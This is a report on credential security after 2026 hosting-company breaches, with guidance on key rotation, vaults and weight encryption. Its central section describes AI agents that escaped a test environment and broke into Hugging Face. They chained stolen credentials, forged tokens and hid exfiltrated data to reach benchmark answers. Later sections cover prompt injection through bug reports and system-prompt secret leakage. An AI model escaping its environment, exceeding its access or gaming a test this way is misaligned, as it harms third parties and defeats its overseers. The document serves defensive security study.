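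1. **Credentials that give access to other credentials or to published software.** These include cloud administrators' keys and the tokens of GitHub owners. Lin (2026), in *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*, describes how an AWS root key, which has unrestricted power over an account, was among the environment variables an attacker reached at the hosting company Zeabur. After revoking such a key, the insurer should look for any new accounts or keys that the thief created with it.
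2. **AI provider keys.** Thieves use these within hours, and an administrator can revoke one in minutes.
3. **Database passwords and the keys that sign users' login tokens.** A thief with a signing key can forge a login for any user. The insurer should block public access to its databases while it works on this step, as Northflank advised.
4. **Certificates, and keys for test systems and minor services.** Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026), instructions from another hosting company after a breach in November, tells customers to have the issuing authority revoke their old certificates.

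The time each replacement takes also matters. Suppose secret *i* causes harm of *hᵢ* dollars an hour while it works and takes *tᵢ* hours to replace. A team that replaces one secret at a time minimises the total harm by starting with the highest value of *hᵢ*/*tᵢ*. For example, a stolen AI key might cost $4,000 an hour, close to the worst cases Google reported, and take 15 minutes to replace. A stolen database password might cost $6,000 an hour and take three hours to replace, because many programs use it. Replacing the password first costs 3 × $6,000 + 3.25 × $4,000 = $31,000. Replacing the AI key first costs 0.25 × $4,000 + 3.25 × $6,000 = $20,500, even though the password does more harm per hour. The formula suits AI keys better than database passwords, because most of the harm from a stolen password may be done within minutes, once the thief has copied the whole database.

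Safeguard recommends creating each new key before revoking the old one, which avoids an outage. If an attacker is already using the old key, it is usually better to revoke it immediately and accept the outage. This can be a hard choice. Railway told customers to replace every variable in its first notice, *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), but it had paused all deployments, so customers could not release new versions of their programs. Railway took about 26 hours to restore builds for everyone. It also asked AI providers to revoke its customers' keys, which protected customers who had not yet read the notice.

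New secrets are safe only once the intruder is out of the supplier's systems. On the evening of October 20, Railway thought it had contained the attacker, but the attacker found another way in and stayed until the next morning. Until the supplier is sure the intruder is gone, the insurer could set a low spending cap on any new AI key.

Closing the account with the supplier does not make stolen secrets safe. Vercel (2026), a hosting company breached in April, warned customers that stolen secrets may still work after they delete their projects, and told them to replace the secrets before deleting the projects. Acquia tells customers to delete old credentials permanently instead of only disabling them, and to check each provider's access logs from the date the intrusion began. The last step is to test that the service rejects each old credential.

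One omission by Zeabur exposed its customers' data. It replaced credentials after its August breach but missed administrator tokens that had no expiry date and that nobody had changed since January 2024. In October, an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variables from 321,810 accounts, according to Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*.

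### Who should hold the key

A customer can reduce how much it has to replace by giving suppliers fewer long-lived keys. For example, before the breach, Northflank offered different ways to connect to a customer's cloud account.

In the simplest arrangement, the customer gives Northflank a long-lived key, which Northflank encrypts and stores. Northflank recommends that the customer instead add a rule at its cloud provider that lets Northflank's identity perform certain tasks. When Northflank needs access, it proves its identity to the cloud provider and receives a credential that soon expires, so it stores no long-lived key. The customer can end this arrangement by deleting the rule.

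Customers can also keep secrets themselves. Northflank was testing a feature that left secrets in the customer's own secret store, and the company could run a customer's programs inside the customer's own cloud account.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What an intruder at the supplier can still do | Cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier stores a long-lived key | Theft by someone who copies only the encrypted database | Decrypt the key and use it until someone revokes it | Little work at first, a lot after a breach |
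| Customer keeps the key | Theft from the supplier's database | Read the key if the program that uses it runs on the supplier's machines | Running and patching the secret store or servers |
| Supplier gets short-lived access | Theft of a key that works for months | Request access while still inside the supplier | More setup, and some services do not support it |

A breach at Airbyte, which moves data between companies' systems, offers some evidence for keeping keys with the customer. Tricot (2026) reports in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* that an attacker took credentials that customers had stored in Airbyte's cloud. The attack did not affect Airbyte Flex, which runs the data-moving software on customers' own infrastructure. Flex may have been harder to reach, or the attacker may already have had enough to steal. Airbyte has since replaced long-lived credentials with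 short-lived ones that have narrower permissions.

Customers who keep their own keys have to protect them, and many would do it worse than a specialist supplier. The companies that ran their own LiteLLM gateways had full control of their keys, but some left the gateway unpatched on the open internet.

Short-lived access is the best choice where a service supports it. Northflank offered it only for AWS and Google Cloud, so customers still had to store most other secrets, including many AI keys. For these, customers can at least give each supplier its own restricted key with a spending cap, which takes almost no effort to set up.

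### Cathedral and Anthropic

A supplier's software can also let intruders into the customer's systems. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through flaws in software Anthropic used. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages in under 12 hours, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

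Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it reached only a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the exposed data included some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or conversations.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the outside product. Both accounts of the speed could be true if Cathedral's 12 hours began when it turned to that product. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The word "some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest, and Anthropic did not say how long the agents had been inside when the first alert came.

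The two companies disagree more sharply about how serious this was, with Anthropic saying that Cathedral overstated the risk. Cathedral gains from a dramatic finding because it sells security services, including to US government agencies, while Anthropic gains from a mild one. The facts they agree on support a middle view. Exposing salaries and private messages is a serious breach for the people concerned, but far less dangerous than the theft of a frontier model. A hostile intruder could still have used the messages to learn who has access to the model's weights and send those people convincing phishing emails.

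Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, and Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. These programmes usually specify which systems researchers may attack and how much data they may read. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing exactly what the agents did. But Cathedral seems to have gone further than Wiz, which stopped after listing what was in DeepSeek's database.

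Anthropic's separation of business systems from model systems may have worked, but the same outcome was possible if Cathedral's agents never tried to reach the weights or ran out of time. A better test would be to collect every password and token that an intruder could find in the business systems, including those in old messages, and check whether any of them opens a system that stores weights or code.

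An attacker who got into Cursor's business tools reached archived source code and support emails, but not the separate system Cursor uses to release its editor or the keys that sign those releases. The extension store had no such protection, and one credential from the stolen data was enough to alter what it delivered to users.

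## Credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that had left a test environment broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that companies and researchers publish for others to download. The agents started with an uploaded dataset and gained administrator rights over two clusters of servers in a single day, using one stolen credential to find the next. The attacker who got into Cursor's business tools three months later also used one stolen credential to find the next.

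Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, three days after it cut off the agents and four days before OpenAI told it whose they were. A much fuller account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on July 27. In it, the company is unusually frank about its own mistakes. Hugging Face recovered records of 17,613 actions, taken between July 9 and July 13. The agents entered its production systems, which serve its users, on Saturday, July 11.

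### Credentials that were already public

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on the site, according to OpenAI's later technical report. The credentials still worked and allowed the agents to upload files as those users.

Such finds are common. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) counted 221,303 working credentials, for many kinds of services, in 6,003 public datasets on the site. Hugging Face had improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens after an earlier break-in (TechRadar, *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*), but the system evidently missed these 14.

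OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. They relayed traffic through one account and stored data in another. Hugging Face could not revoke any of those credentials.

### From a dataset to a password

When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, a program called a worker opens it, for instance to show visitors the first few rows. A settings file in the dataset specifies where the data is. On July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the worker's own machine, and the worker returned their contents. Earlier attempts to make the worker fetch data from internal network addresses had failed because it accepted only approved addresses, but that check did not cover local files.

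The files included the worker's environment variables, which held Amazon cloud keys and a database password with no expiry date. The agents obtained these without running any code on the machine. They then used a second flaw in the same program to run their own commands on 41 workers, by OpenAI's count.

### From one worker to two clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers on clusters, groups of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells access-control tools, follows the agents from the worker to the cluster's secrets:

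1. Kubernetes by default gives each program a token for contacting the cluster's control system. The agents read the worker's token at 10:10 UTC on July 11.
2. Amazon's cloud has an internal address where a machine can collect its own temporary credentials. Hugging Face had not blocked workers from using that address, so the agents collected the machine's credentials, which allowed more than the worker's did.
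3. With the machine's credentials, they requested 24-hour tokens for the cluster's storage driver, the software that connects programs to disks. The driver had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster.
4. They used this permission to start a program with access to all of a machine's files, which gave them full control of the machine. Hugging Face had no rule that rejected such programs.
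5. They then read the cluster's stored secrets, including a single object that contained 136 keys.

trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) reports that the agents' programs spread to eleven machines in this way. OpenAI's report says only that they spread to at least one.

Two of the 136 keys made most of the later intrusion possible. One let computers join Hugging Face's private network, which runs on software from Tailscale. Hugging Face used it for machines that automatically test code, but anyone with the key could use it repeatedly and from anywhere. Tailscale (2026) acknowledged in a self-critical post that the agents had added 181 machines from outside, each with the same access as a test machine. The key had worked as designed, and Tailscale found no flaw in its own software.

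The other key belonged to an internal service that connects to the clusters. Hugging Face had given the service this one key for all of them, with full administrator's rights. At 22:43, about twelve and a half hours after reading the worker's token, the agents used the key to become administrators of two clusters within one second. According to Delinea, they also reached most of the other clusters that accepted it. OpenAI again reports less access, listing only administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a program with access to a machine's files in another.

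The agents also found a key that signs login tokens and used it to forge tokens. Hugging Face saw them use the forged tokens only to read their own private datasets.

### What the agents read and what they could not reach

The agents were looking for the answers to their test. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain the test's challenges and solutions, according to the Hugging Face summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They also read some operational records of users' search queries and downloaded four private code repositories. They had permission to change code, but no change they made reached a released product.

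Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), or with the software it publishes. OpenAI first said that the agents took the test solutions from Hugging Face's "production database", but later accounts describe a login to a smaller internal database, with no sign of changes or bulk copying. The site's main database accepted connections only from approved addresses, and the agents' two attempts to reach it timed out.

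Permissions stopped the agents elsewhere too. Amazon's cloud denied every attempt to use the machine's credentials to change or delete something, though the agents had marked the destructive requests as trial runs. Hugging Face's systems blocked 84 operations on the company's credential store and cluster keys.

The loss was limited to five datasets, small for an intrusion with this much access, partly because the agents had a narrow goal. A thief after private models or customers' data would have had reason to keep going, and someone trying to plant malware would have made more use of the permission to change code.

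### Containment

Hugging Face's monitoring system uses language models to sort through security alerts. It correctly linked the signs of the attack, but did not rate them serious enough to call the staff on duty that weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's engineers closed both flaws in the dataset worker, rebuilt the machines the agents had taken over, and revoked the credentials they knew the agents had touched. They then replaced the other credentials that the company's infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered. They also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution.

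Hugging Face had good reason to replace so much, because its first count of exposed secrets was too low. The agents had scrambled much of the data they sent out, and an initial scan of the captured traffic found very few secrets. After engineers worked out how to unscramble the data, they found about four times as many. On July 20, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about replacing credentials that OpenAI's own investigation had found.

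The investigators also had to avoid leaking the credentials again. They first sent the attack logs to commercial AI models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own servers, which kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

To make it harder to move between systems, Hugging Face blocked workers from the address that gives out machines' credentials and added rules about which programs a cluster will start. It shut down the service with the shared administrator's credential and began rebuilding it. It also promised tools to flag tokens used from unexpected places. Such tools could have exposed the agents early, since they used an Amazon machine's credentials from addresses belonging to two other hosting companies.

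According to Akeyless, which sells tools for storing secrets, agents also read hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, and one used leftover signing-key material to create an administrator credential for itself.

### Was it an ordinary breach?

Several security companies think the attacker was the only unusual thing about this breach. Elastic calls the agents' path "familiar". Benny Lakunishok of Zero Networks similarly argues in eSecurityPlanet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that the real breach was what happened after the agents got in. GitGuardian blames long-lasting credentials for most of the damage. All of them sell products that address the part of the attack they emphasise, but Hugging Face's account of its mistakes largely supports them. Once the agents were running commands on a worker, they mostly used valid credentials and permissions that Hugging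 Face had granted.

The way the intruders got in fits the claim less well. Nobody at Hugging Face knew about the flaws in the dataset worker, so there was no patch to install, and faster patching would not have helped. With React2Shell, by contrast, owners had 11 months to act.

Patching removes only flaws that somebody has found and fixed, but an owner can look for others. The two flaws in the dataset worker were of familiar kinds. One let strangers choose which files a program reads, and the other ran commands hidden in a settings file, much as SQL injection runs commands hidden in a web form. A careful review of the worker's code might have caught both. But no review finds everything, so the owner also has to plan for an intruder taking control of the worker.

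Better handling of credentials would have made the most difference at that point:

| Practice | What it would have prevented | What the agents could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the 14 exposed user credentials | Uploads from those accounts | Uploaded the same dataset from a new account |
| Keeping lasting secrets out of the worker's environment | Theft of the database password and cloud keys by reading a file | Run commands on the worker |
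| Blocking workers from the machine's credentials | The step from worker to machine by this route | Looked for another route |
| Separate, limited credentials for each cluster | Control of two clusters with one key | Used whatever they held in the first cluster |
| Giving network access only to verified test machines | The 181 outside machines | Used the network from a machine they had taken over |
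| Signing tokens through a separate service | Theft of the signing key | Requested signatures while still inside |

None of these practices would have prevented the first break-in, but together they would probably have confined it to the workers, which mostly handle already public data. This is uncertain because the agents had time to look for other routes. Still, the most damaging step, the spread from one cluster to two, depended on a shared administrator's credential that Hugging Face says it set up wrongly.

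Tailscale's remedy for its part of the problem is short-lived access like Northflank's. The cloud provider confirms each test machine's identity, so there is no stored key for outside machines to use. Tailscale offered this before the intrusion, but admits that too few customers used it and that it should have made the safer option more obvious.

### An attacker that does not get tired

A skilled person could have taken every step the agents took. The hard part was finding the right sequence among thousands of dead ends. Most of the recorded actions failed, and only 271 of the recorded actions, about 1.5%, belonged to the phases in which the agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems.

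An attacker can usually see whether each step of an attack worked before trying the next, so they don't have to guess the whole sequence at once. If an attack takes five steps, and at each one the attacker has 1,000 things to try and only the last works, the attack takes 5,000 attempts. A person who makes one attempt every five minutes, eight hours a day, would need 52 working days. On July 11 the agents carried out 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At that pace, 5,000 attempts take less than 16 hours.

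Companies often leave a minor weakness in place because it looks harmless on its own. One team might accept that a storage driver has too many permissions, while another accepts that several clusters share a credential. Accepting these risks was more reasonable when an attacker needed weeks of work to discover that the two could be combined. Delinea argues that owners should now ask what a weakness could be combined with, instead of whether it is exploitable on its own.

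A person may give up on a system that is merely tedious to search, but an agent can keep going. Permissions and token expiry hold up much better against an agent, because repeating a request won't get it past a correctly set permission or make an expired token work.

The agents' persistence also gave Hugging Face more chances to notice them. The system refused 84 of their requests to the credential store, and an alarm on the first few could have called someone in on Saturday night. A careful human thief might have accessed the store only once, with the right key.

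## Keeping credentials out of the reach of AI agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face got far into its systems because programs there stored long-lived credentials where the agents could easily get them. Many companies now put credentials within reach of their own agents, because an agent that fixes bugs needs access to the code and one that answers customers needs access to their records.

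An ordinary program uses a key only in the ways its code specifies, but prompt injection can lead an agent to misuse its key. Anything in the agent's context (the text the model works from) can also appear in its answers, in code it writes or in logs. METR's agent handed over its key when an intruder asked for it.

Telling a model to keep a secret is weak protection. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a secret code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models to protect it. Of these, 296 revealed it at least once. The other 67 either dropped out of the test or had not revealed the code when it ended, and they might still reveal it under a longer attack.

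A key can also enter the model's context by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 "skills", add-ons that combine written instructions for an agent with small programs. Of these, 520 exposed credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 on purpose. Among the careless ones, 73.5% of the faults involved output, such as debugging messages, that printed a credential. Such a message does little harm on a developer's own screen, but agent software copies a program's output into the model's context, where an attacker can use a planted instruction to retrieve the credential.

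### How agents get their keys

Many agents reach other services through tool servers, which are programs that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to offer a model functions such as searching a database or posting a message. The safest common way to connect a tool server to a service is OAuth, in which the user approves the connection and the service issues a token with limited permissions, usually for a short time. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services do not support OAuth. For those services, the tool server needs a long-lived API key, which often sits in a settings file on the user's computer.

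*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) estimated how common this is by having a language model read the descriptions of 5,205 open-source projects, without checking the servers' code. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% used long-lived keys or tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The model could not identify the type of credential for another 26.4%. Even if all of those used OAuth, its share would be about 35%. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells tools for managing such credentials.

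These figures concern the credentials a tool server uses to reach other services. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what servers require from anyone who connects to them. Of 7,973 live servers on the internet, 41% required no login, 30% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed key or token. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. In a smaller sample, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth.

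OAuth also has to work correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. Many of the flaws could expose private data or let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample was limited to servers that the researchers could register with automatically and test from outside, so it may not be typical.

Using a long-lived key is much more common than publishing one. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked, and partly blames setup guides that tell users to put keys in those files. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), which scanned the code of 14,353 tool servers, found apparent secrets in only 0.69% of them, or 0.26% after correcting for false alarms. Tool server developers seem fairly careful with their own keys, and more leaks probably come from users who install the servers and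 then upload their settings.

Users also paste keys into the conversation. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, searched 230,935 sessions with an agent for security testing and found credentials in the prompts of 1,059 (0.46%). The credentials included 232 different OpenAI project keys from 112 usernames. Many users had pasted the contents of a settings file. The agent's maker collects session logs by default, so it also received the keys. The rate may differ among ordinary users, who know less about the risk but also handle fewer credentials.

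*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found 34 different keys that users had supplied in a collection of conversations about programming, and some keys in the collection were still in use. Users sometimes supply credentials because they are following instructions. For example, an NVIDIA tutorial on running Claude Code in a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, tells users to paste a GitHub token into the conversation.

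Agents may also publish keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but did not confirm that any of the strings worked.

### A vault that makes the call

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe a way to let an agent use a key without holding it. They work for Corvic AI, whose product they tested. Their threat analysis divides the misuse of a key into five stages:

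1. **Introduction.** Someone puts a reusable key in a prompt, a program or a tool's settings.
2. **Propagation.** The conversation history, logs, error messages and the agent's stored memory each keep a copy.
3. **Trigger.** An injected instruction, a malicious tool or an ordinary mistake leads the agent to reveal or misuse the key.
4. **Execution.** The key's permissions allow someone to read, change or delete data, or to run up a bill.
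5. **Persistence.** The key continues to work elsewhere after the conversation ends.

The vault is meant to eliminate introduction and propagation. It stores each key in a "connector", a record that also contains the service's address. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request, a component outside the agent's environment adds the key, but only if the request is going to the stored address.

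The team ran two experiments on September 27, 2026, inside the sandbox where Corvic's product runs agents' code. One used a connector for GitHub and the other used one for FRED, a database of economic statistics. The team wrote down every check's expected result in advance. One check required a logged-in GitHub request to succeed, because a sandbox with no network connection would have passed all the secrecy checks. Other checks searched for keys in environment variables and in files where programs often keep them. The team also sent requests to OpenAI and to three websites that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would attach another service's key.

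All 16 checks gave the expected security result. GitHub accepted the request although the agent's code had supplied no key, and none of the other sites received a key. The sandbox could not reach the internal cloud addresses that give out a machine's credentials, which the agents at Hugging Face had used to move beyond the worker. The FRED request failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of it. The error exposed nothing, but someone still has to set up each connector correctly.

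The experiments had no baseline, because the team did not run the same checks on a rival product or on an agent with a key in its environment. The team also did not try to manipulate an agent into misusing a connector, or test what happens if an attacker takes over a connected service. A compromised service could copy the key from a request or repeat it in a reply. The results support only the claim that code in this sandbox could not find the key in the usual places.

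Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5. They judged that the vault cuts the risk of a pasted secret from 25 to 4, but the risk of a connector with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. The second risk falls less because the vault keeps a key secret but doesn't limit what the key can do.

Other companies have adopted the same basic design. Anthropic advises customers who need high security to run a proxy outside the agent's environment and have it add the key to requests. Docker can keep keys in the computer's password store, and it separates storing a key from approving where an agent may use it.

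### Agent Authenticator

Keys stored in a vault would still work for anyone who stole them. In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes replacing them with signing keys that cannot leave a computer's secure hardware. The design borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with such a key instead of a password. An agent can't use an ordinary passkey because a person has to confirm each login, for instance with a fingerprint.

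Ganesan identifies four classes of failure in five incidents from 2025 and 2026:

- **Ambient bearer secrets.** The agent and other programs on the machine can read the credential, and anyone who copies it can use it from anywhere.
- **In-agent controls.** The safeguards run inside the agent, so text that manipulates the agent can also switch them off.
- **Over-broad scope.** The credential allows much more than the task needs, for much longer.
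- **Missing attribution.** The service cannot tell the agent's actions from its user's, or find out who authorised them.

The protocol begins with registration, after which the agent can make requests:

1. The *runtime*, the program that launches the agent and controls its network connections, asks a service such as GitHub to register the agent. The service replies with a random number.
2. The *authenticator*, a separate program, creates a pair of keys for that service alone in the secure hardware. It sends the service the public key and an attestation, a signed statement about the key's protection that includes the random number.
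3. A person reviews a *mandate* and signs it with their own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The service checks everything and stores the public key.
4. When the agent later wants to do something, the service sends a new random challenge. The runtime reads the service's address from the live connection, so injected text cannot substitute another.
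5. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs approval, it sends a summary to the person's device, and the person approves or refuses.
6. The authenticator signs the request. The service checks the signature, challenge and mandate, then issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

The agent signs the data *A* = (service, address, challenge, Hash(mandate), counter, action), with a few fields omitted here. Its signature is Sign(*k*, *A*), where *k* is its private key. If the action needs approval, the person's device adds a signature on Hash(*A*). Because *A* specifies one action and contains a challenge that the service accepts only once, nobody can reuse the approval for something else. The counter goes up with every signature. If the counter fails to rise, the service revokes the key because someone may have cloned it.

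Ganesan has not built a full version of the design and reports no measurements. Ganesan instead judges what it would have done in the five incidents, concluding that it would have blocked three and contained two. In one of the three it would have blocked, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines in 2025, partly by running the AI tools on those machines to search for secrets. With this design, the packages would have found no keys on the disk.

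That is plausible only if every service the developers use accepts the new signatures. For a service that does not, the authenticator can obtain an ordinary token and keep it from the model, much as a vault would. Malware on the same machine could also request signatures from the authenticator. The authenticator should reject requests from any program it did not launch, but on most desktop computers an intruder with administrator rights can bypass that check.

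### One change request under three arrangements

Suppose a developer at the insurance company asks an agent to fix a bug and open a change request, which colleagues review before adding the new code to the program. The bug report contains a hidden instruction to send any credentials to an attacker's server, and the agent obeys.

In the simplest arrangement, the developer's long-lived GitHub token is in an environment variable. The agent reads the token and sends it to the attacker, who can then use it from their own computer on every repository the developer can access. The damage would be worse with an owner's token like the one LiteLLM gave its agent platform.

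The company could instead issue a token for each task. It might last an hour and allow the agent to read one repository, upload changes to a separate branch and open a change request, but not to approve one. The attacker could still steal this token and copy the code within the hour, but could not reach other repositories or add anything to the main program without an employee's approval.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a version of the vault arrangement for Claude Code on the web. The agent works in a sandbox with a restricted credential for a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the agent is uploading to the right branch. If both pass, it attaches the GitHub token and forwards the request.

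| Arrangement | What the attacker can copy | How long the GitHub access lasts | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived token in the environment | The developer's GitHub token | Until someone revokes it | Read and change everything the developer can |
| Short-lived restricted token | A token for one repository | Up to an hour | Read that repository and propose malicious changes |
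| Vault or proxy makes the call | No GitHub token, only the proxy credential | While the proxy accepts the agent's requests | Steer the agent into putting malicious code on its branch |

In all three arrangements, the agent can also leak code it has read if its sandbox can connect to the attacker's server. Anthropic therefore limits which sites the sandbox can reach.

The proxy's checks matter as much as hiding the token. If a proxy attached an owner's token to any request the agent made, an attacker could use the agent to change every repository without ever seeing the token. A company should therefore put a restricted token behind the proxy.

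In GitHub's own system for running agents, the agent gets no secrets and has read-only access to the repository. It writes down its proposed changes, and a separate job with limited permissions checks and applies them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the company designed the system on the assumption that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't.

### Misusing access without seeing a key

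In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could post a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository and wait for someone's agent to read it. The agent then copied material from the user's private repositories into a public change request. The attacker never needed the agent's GitHub token, so keeping it in a vault would not have helped if the vault had made the same calls for the agent.

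Ganesan attributes this failure to a single token that covered every repository the user could reach. A token limited to the public repository would have kept the private code safe. But even narrow permissions can cause harm when used together. An agent's job may include reading customer files and sending emails, but emailing a customer's file to a stranger is a breach. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that a series of individually authorised steps can produce a result that nobody approved. The insurer could reduce this risk by giving the agent that reads strangers' messages no access to customer files, or no way to send anything outside the company.

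When a task needs both kinds of access, a person can approve the risky step. Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for actions such as payments, deletions, publishing and changes to permissions. If an agent asks for approval of every action, people start to click "approve" without reading the requests. Anthropic says that sandboxing cut such requests by 84% in its own use. A cut of that size would reduce 50 requests a day to eight, which might be few enough for a developer to read each one.

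The approver also needs to see the real action, because a manipulated agent could describe it misleadingly. In Ganesan's design, the summary of the action comes from the authenticator, and the person's signature covers the exact request. The attacker at LiteLLM approved a malicious release with a stolen GitHub token, which could not produce such a signature. Nobody has tested whether people would read these summaries carefully.

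Records of who authorised each action help after approval and permissions have failed. When an agent uses its developer's token, the service's log shows only the developer's name. Ganesan's authenticator would record the agent, the person who signed its mandate, the action and the result, including any refusal. Each entry would contain a hash of the one before it, so deleting or changing an entry later would break the chain of hashes. With this record, the insurer could find everything the agent did through outside services after it read the malicious bug report, and decide what to undo.

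## Encrypting model weights and controlling the keys

Model weights are harder to hide than API keys. A vault can keep an API key from an agent because the agent never needs to read it, but the processor has to read the weights whenever the model runs. An AI company can encrypt the weights everywhere outside the processor, but anyone who can use the decryption key can unlock them. Protecting the weights therefore depends largely on controlling who can use that key.

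### Why weights are harder to protect than passwords

A well-run website stores only a scrambled version of each user's password. At login, it scrambles what the user types and checks whether the two versions match, so it never has to recover the original password. A model, however, needs the actual numbers in its weights to calculate with them. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they are not yet mature enough to run AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

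Nobody can revoke stolen weights the way they can change a stolen password. When attackers copied customers' unfinished weights from Fireworks, the customers could replace their API keys but could not disable the copies. A thief can run a stolen model on their own machines indefinitely, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

The size of the weights helps the defender because a thief needs time to copy them, whereas an encryption key can be copied in an instant. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, most of them weights. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take up a terabyte, about 30 billion times the size of a typical 32-byte key.

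### Encryption at rest and hardware security modules

RAND recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and keeping them on secure servers instead of local devices. Companies can use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first. The AES-GCM cipher can encrypt only about 69 gigabytes in a single operation, so a terabyte of weights has to be split into at least 15 pieces. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that using one key for many models, or to encrypt the same weights repeatedly, can exceed the amount of data a cipher can safely protect with that key.

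The second key can go in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and does not release them. In 2024 the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies listed such modules among the ways to isolate weights, along with protected vaults and separate network zones. A module cannot run a large model, so the weights still have to move from storage to a server that can.

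As with any envelope encryption, a thief who has permission to use the key can decrypt the weights without copying the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a model owner's administrator account at AWS. The intruder finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's policy to give themselves access, and uses the key service to decrypt them.

Encrypted weights are still worth guarding, because a thief can keep a copy for years and wait for someone to leak the key or break the cipher.

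### Releasing the key only to approved software

Encryption at rest stops protecting the weights once a server decrypts them. On an ordinary server, an intruder with administrator rights can read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside an area of memory, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that even the operating system cannot read. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure offer versions of confidential computing.

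The enclave receives the key only after it has proved what software it is running. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this works as follows:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of each piece of software and combines it with the previous result: *Rᵢ* = Hash(*Rᵢ₋₁*, Hash(*programᵢ*)). Changing any piece changes the final value, called the measurement.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the measurement and the temporary public key.
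3. The enclave sends the attestation to a key service, along with the encrypted data key. The service checks the signature and compares the measurement with those its policy allows.
4. If they match, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it back. Other programs on the machine may relay this message, but only the enclave can read it.
5. The enclave uses the data key to decrypt the weights inside protected memory.

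A mistake in the policy can undo all of this. Some enclaves have a debug mode that lets an operator watch the program run. If the key service accepts an enclave in that mode, an intruder can probably extract the weights. When someone finds a flaw in the enclave software, the company has to install a new version and also remove the old version's measurement from the policy so that the service stops accepting it, just as it has to revoke a leaked key as well as replace it. Otherwise an intruder can start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the weights.

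An attestation, like the signature on LiteLLM's malicious release, does not prove that the software is safe. If an intruder alters the enclave program before the company builds and approves it, the hardware will attest to the altered program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting everyone who relies on the enclave inspect its source code, build it independently and check that the builds are identical.

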